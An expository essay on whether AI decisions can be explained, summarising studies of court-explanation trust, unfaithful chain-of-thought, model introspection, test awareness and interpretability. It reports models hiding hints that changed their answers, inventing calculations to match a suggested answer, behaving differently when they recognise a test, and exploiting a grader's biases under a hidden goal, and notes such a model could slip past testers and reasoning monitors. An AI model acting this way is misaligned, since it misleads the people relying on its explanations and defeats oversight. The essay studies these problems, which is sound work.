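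Institutions may also have their own reasons to give explanations. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) reports average scores on a scale of one to seven. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

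These effects are fairly large for a few paragraphs of text, although people who imagine losing a case may behave differently from people who have lost one. The effects fit earlier work by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, who found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that part of the gap can be offset.

The researchers in Dublin present the result as good news for courts. Whether it is depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings against people, of which 100 are wrong, and explanations reduce the number of appeals from 400 to 300:

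| | Appeals against right rulings (of 900) | Appeals against wrong rulings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 360 | 40 |
| Explanation reassures everyone equally | 270 | 30 |
| Explanation helps people spot errors | 230 | 70 |

The total falls by the same amount in both cases. But in one case ten more wrong rulings go unchallenged, and in the other 30 more wrong rulings come before a higher court. We can't tell from the reported averages which case is closer to the truth, because they don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones.

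Explanations may increase trust even when the decision is bad. According to ResponseSource, the explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. People do deserve respect from a court, and a losing party who understands a sound ruling avoids the cost of a hopeless appeal. But a polite, well-written explanation of a bad ruling could also make people feel respected. Persuasive explanations have had a similar effect on users of AI systems, who followed the system more often when it was wrong.

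How bad it would be for explanations to discourage appeals depends partly on what appeals are for. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of why litigants should get explanations of AI used in court. If appeals matter because they correct errors, a court should want explanations to discourage only hopeless appeals. If they matter because people have a right to take part in decisions about themselves, a litigant loses nothing by choosing not to appeal, provided she understands what she is giving up. On either view, a litigant is wronged if she is put off appealing because the explanation left out the weak point in the ruling.

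The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with some rulings that contain a mistake, such as a wrong date or a previous conviction that belongs to someone else. If explanations made people more likely to appeal against those rulings and less likely to appeal against the others, courts could welcome the overall fall in appeals. Banks could run the same test on their refusal letters, although a bank that profits from fewer complaints may not want to.

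## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

If a bank used a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide on loans, it could ask the model why an application was refused. The model would generate an answer in plain English, and the bank could ask follow-up questions. But the answer would be more text from the same model, and the bank would need some reason to think that the text described how the model reached its decision.

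A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Suppose it reads the woman's application and writes "refuse". When an officer asks why, the model calculates its reply from the application, the refusal and the question. The reply comes after the decision, so it can't have influenced the decision. The model may draw on traces of its earlier calculations, but it could also produce a sensible reply without them, just as a person could after reading the application if they knew how banks work.

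Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model calculates each new token from everything written so far. But each token takes a great deal of calculation, most of which never appears as words. Researchers with access to the model can record the numbers in this calculation and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. An officer could therefore have a reply, a chain of thought and a record of internal activity for the same refusal, and these might conflict.

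### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a disagreement of this kind in a simple sum. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a sort of memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

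The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain things, but learned to add because training favoured any calculation that gave the right totals. Its reply was what a person would probably have said, much like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing their stockings.

To find these calculations, the researchers trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. Each of its 30 million features responds to a particular pattern, which people can often name. The researchers traced how the active features affected one another and the answer. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they checked their findings by changing features in the original model. For example, the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to a journal article from 1995. When they replaced it with the feature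 for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because changing the feature changed the output as the researchers had predicted. But the researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

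A chain of thought might be more accurate than a reply, since the model writes it before the answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model:

1. They give it a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to C.
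4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They added hints to the prompt, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested, and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reported results for models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

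In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 models, most of them newer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and depended little on model size.

That looks like a great improvement since 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39 percent in one and 74.8 percent in the other. Young suggests that blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model account for the difference. Young also scored the same cases by a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges:

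| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
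| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The keyword search counts any mention of a professor, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. This difference probably explains most of the gap for that hint. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in about half the cases they seem to have written as though the professor had made no difference.

In some of the unacknowledged cases, the hint's content may not have influenced the answer. A model that was undecided between B and C might switch to C merely because the prompt's wording changed. But chance can't easily explain why the rate is so much lower for some hints than for others.

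The most worrying figures for an applicant are those for the final answer, which may be the only text she sees. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' chains of thought and 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Lindsey and colleagues traced what can happen inside a model when someone suggests an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but internally it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning arrived at those instead. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever they suggested. Anyone can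 run the check of changing the suggestion and reading the result.

A chain of thought can also mention everything relevant without affecting the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a good deal from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, and concludes that the reasoning's influence depends on the task's difficulty. This makes sense, because a model that can't reach an answer without writing out the steps has to get at least some of its information from them. A model that can decide on a loan in one step doesn't need to write out its reasoning, so its chain of thought may have little effect on the decision.

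### When the cue is in the file

A bank's model would be more likely to find a cue in a document than to hear one from a professor. It might look up the applicant's correspondence, for example, and learn her religion or politics. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied something similar in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's own views.

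Sometimes this evidence was in the user's message, and sometimes the same text arrived as the result of a search that the model appeared to have made. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers then measured how often the answer took the user's side without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

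unrecorded share = share of answers that take the user's side × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers take the user's side, and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning for 60 percent of those, then 20 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) take the user's side with no record of that decision in the reasoning.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a search than when it came from the user. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. The gap between search evidence and user evidence ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

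Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, although the researchers excluded cases where the model had already taken a firm side without the evidence. A second AI judge found more recorded decisions for every model, but the same overall pattern. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a bank has good reason to doubt that the reasoning will include everything in the file that affected the decision.

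### Can a model report on its own state?

The false reply about addition doesn't show that a model can never report its own calculations. To test whether it can, researchers need to know what the right report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put something into the model for it to report. In one case, he recorded the internal numbers of Claude Opus 4.1 while it read text in capitals, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. It replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

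The two best models did this about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the right strength and in the right layer. He stresses that the models usually failed, that the setting is unnatural, and that they often added details nobody could verify. He requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state before describing it, which he admits he did not show directly.

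Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the officer's question. He inserted a word that didn't fit, "bread", into the model's output as if the model had written it, and then asked about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model said it had intended the word. It's encouraging that the answer depended on the model's earlier internal state and not just on the text. However, Lindsey had planted the intention the model claimed, so its answer also resembles those of people in the choice-blindness experiments, who defended a face they had not chosen.

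Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, turned the first experiment into a test with definite answers. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model which position they had changed. The three models averaged between 44 and 66 percent correct, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten positions. The researchers also found small groups of components that affect whether a model reports a change, and others that help select the position. But they had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The models also gave false alarms. With one way of labelling the positions, one model reported a change in 87 percent of the trials that had none.

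Critics doubt that this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may only be detecting that something is odd. It compares internal changes with equally odd changes to the prompt, since a model that introspects should pick out only the internal ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that the results reflect more than a general tendency to answer yes, but says nobody knows whether the same mechanism is involved in other kinds of self-report. The dispute matters less than it seems for explaining decisions, because an officer needs to know which facts led to the refusal, and a model that detects a planted thought one time in five is far from able to identify them.

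*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on more ordinary self-knowledge is mixed. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that a model predicted itself better than other models trained on the same information could. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

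### Training a model to explain itself

Developers could try to train models to give accurate explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing inspection methods to find the right answers to questions about a model, then trained models to give those answers. Some questions were about what a particular internal feature responds to, and others were about whether the model's answer would change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B".

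These are the scores, out of 100, for describing the internals of a small model called Llama-3.1-8B. The columns use different measures, so only comparisons within a column mean anything:

| Model giving the explanation | New features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
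| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No model, just the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The model explained itself better than the larger, more capable model explained it. But the model's predecessor explained it about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from similarity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense, because they trained a copy to describe the original, and the training changed the copy. The copy also learns from other inspection methods, so it will probably learn their mistakes too.

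The questions about removing part of the prompt are the most useful for a bank, which can test the answers rather than trust them. If the model replies that it refused the loan because the woman owes £9,000, the officer can change the figure to £900, run the model again and see whether it still refuses.

### The words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic offered an account of which internal states a model can put into words at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its chance of producing each word, either next or later in the text. This is a gradient, like the one behind a saliency map, but they average it over a thousand prompts:

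J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, and h_final is the state from which the model chooses its words. The average matters because it reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say, not what it leads to in one text. Applying J to a state, and then the model's last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers, while the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

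Only a few such words are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of its internal states, but not with the much larger remainder of its processing. That remainder can fairly be called the model's tacit knowledge. It may include the table of last digits, which would explain why the model described the schoolbook method instead, but this is a guess.

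The method finds only concepts that match a single token, and many important ones don't. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers think the method captures the set of reportable states only approximately and incompletely.

### Can the system tell that it is being tested?

The argument from reliability holds only if a system behaves in use as it did when people tested it. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use, so good test results may not be enough reason for the bank to do without explanations.

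Suppose that a system recognises a share q of its tests and never fails those, but fails a share p of all other cases. Its failure rate in the tests is then (1 − q) × p. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the usual 95 percent limit on p is no longer 3 in 1,000 but about

3 / (1000 × (1 − q))

If the system recognises 90 percent of the tests, only the other 100 provide evidence about p, and the limit rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. If it recognises all of them, the clean record sets no limit, however many tests there were. Testers rarely know q, so they can't simply correct for it.

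Researchers can get some idea of how often a model recognises a test by counting how often its reasoning mentions being tested. Gema and colleagues found that 11 of their 15 models did this less than 5 percent of the time under every condition, but the rate reached 14.1 percent for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6 percent for Inkling. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed that they recognised an evaluation.

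These counts miss anything the model recognizes but doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" among a model's internal states during safety tests. When they suppressed those states, the model showed some harmful tendencies that the tests had not revealed.

Some track records avoid this problem. The Swedish screening trial measured outcomes for real patients in the ordinary programme, so there was no artificial test for the system to detect, and there is little reason to think that a mammogram-reading network distinguishes a trial from routine work. The problem is most serious for language models that act on their own, because testers have to invent situations to see whether the models would do something rare and harmful.

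### How much can inspection assure?

Orgad and colleagues think that developers of capable systems will have to examine the internals of their models. They argue that external tests can't fully establish a model's goals, and they doubt that such tests alone can rule out a hidden backdoor. Anthropic similarly describes its work on model internals as a way to check whether a model is trustworthy.

An experiment on a model trained to have a hidden goal gives some support to this view. The model learned to exploit the known biases of the program that scored its answers, and training penalised it for mentioning them, so asking it about its motives would have been little use. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. The model tended to follow a poem with a rhyme about writing the poem, and suppressing the features related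 to the biases cut the chance that it would begin such a rhyme from about 48 percent to 12 percent in one example. But the researchers knew the hidden goal before they looked, an advantage that someone inspecting an ordinary model would not have.

The same researchers warn that a model may perform calculations that their method can't detect. Finding a suspicious feature can therefore be a good reason to delay a release, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability research has had little practical effect so far. Many studies use small models or examine only the next token, and most methods require access to parameters that companies keep secret. In one comparison, ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods based on the models' internals.

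Reading chains of thought is useful in a similarly limited way. According to Young, Baker and colleagues think the chains can be very informative for monitoring even if they are not entirely faithful. A monitor needs only enough signs of trouble to catch a good share of bad decisions, not a complete and accurate account of the calculation.

Several imperfect checks might therefore do better than one, as two readers of a mammogram do. But tests, a monitor that reads the reasoning, and inspection of the model's internals may all miss the same faults. A model that recognises a test without writing this down could get past both the testers and the monitor. Even unreliable inspection would then be useful if it catches some of the faults the other two miss.
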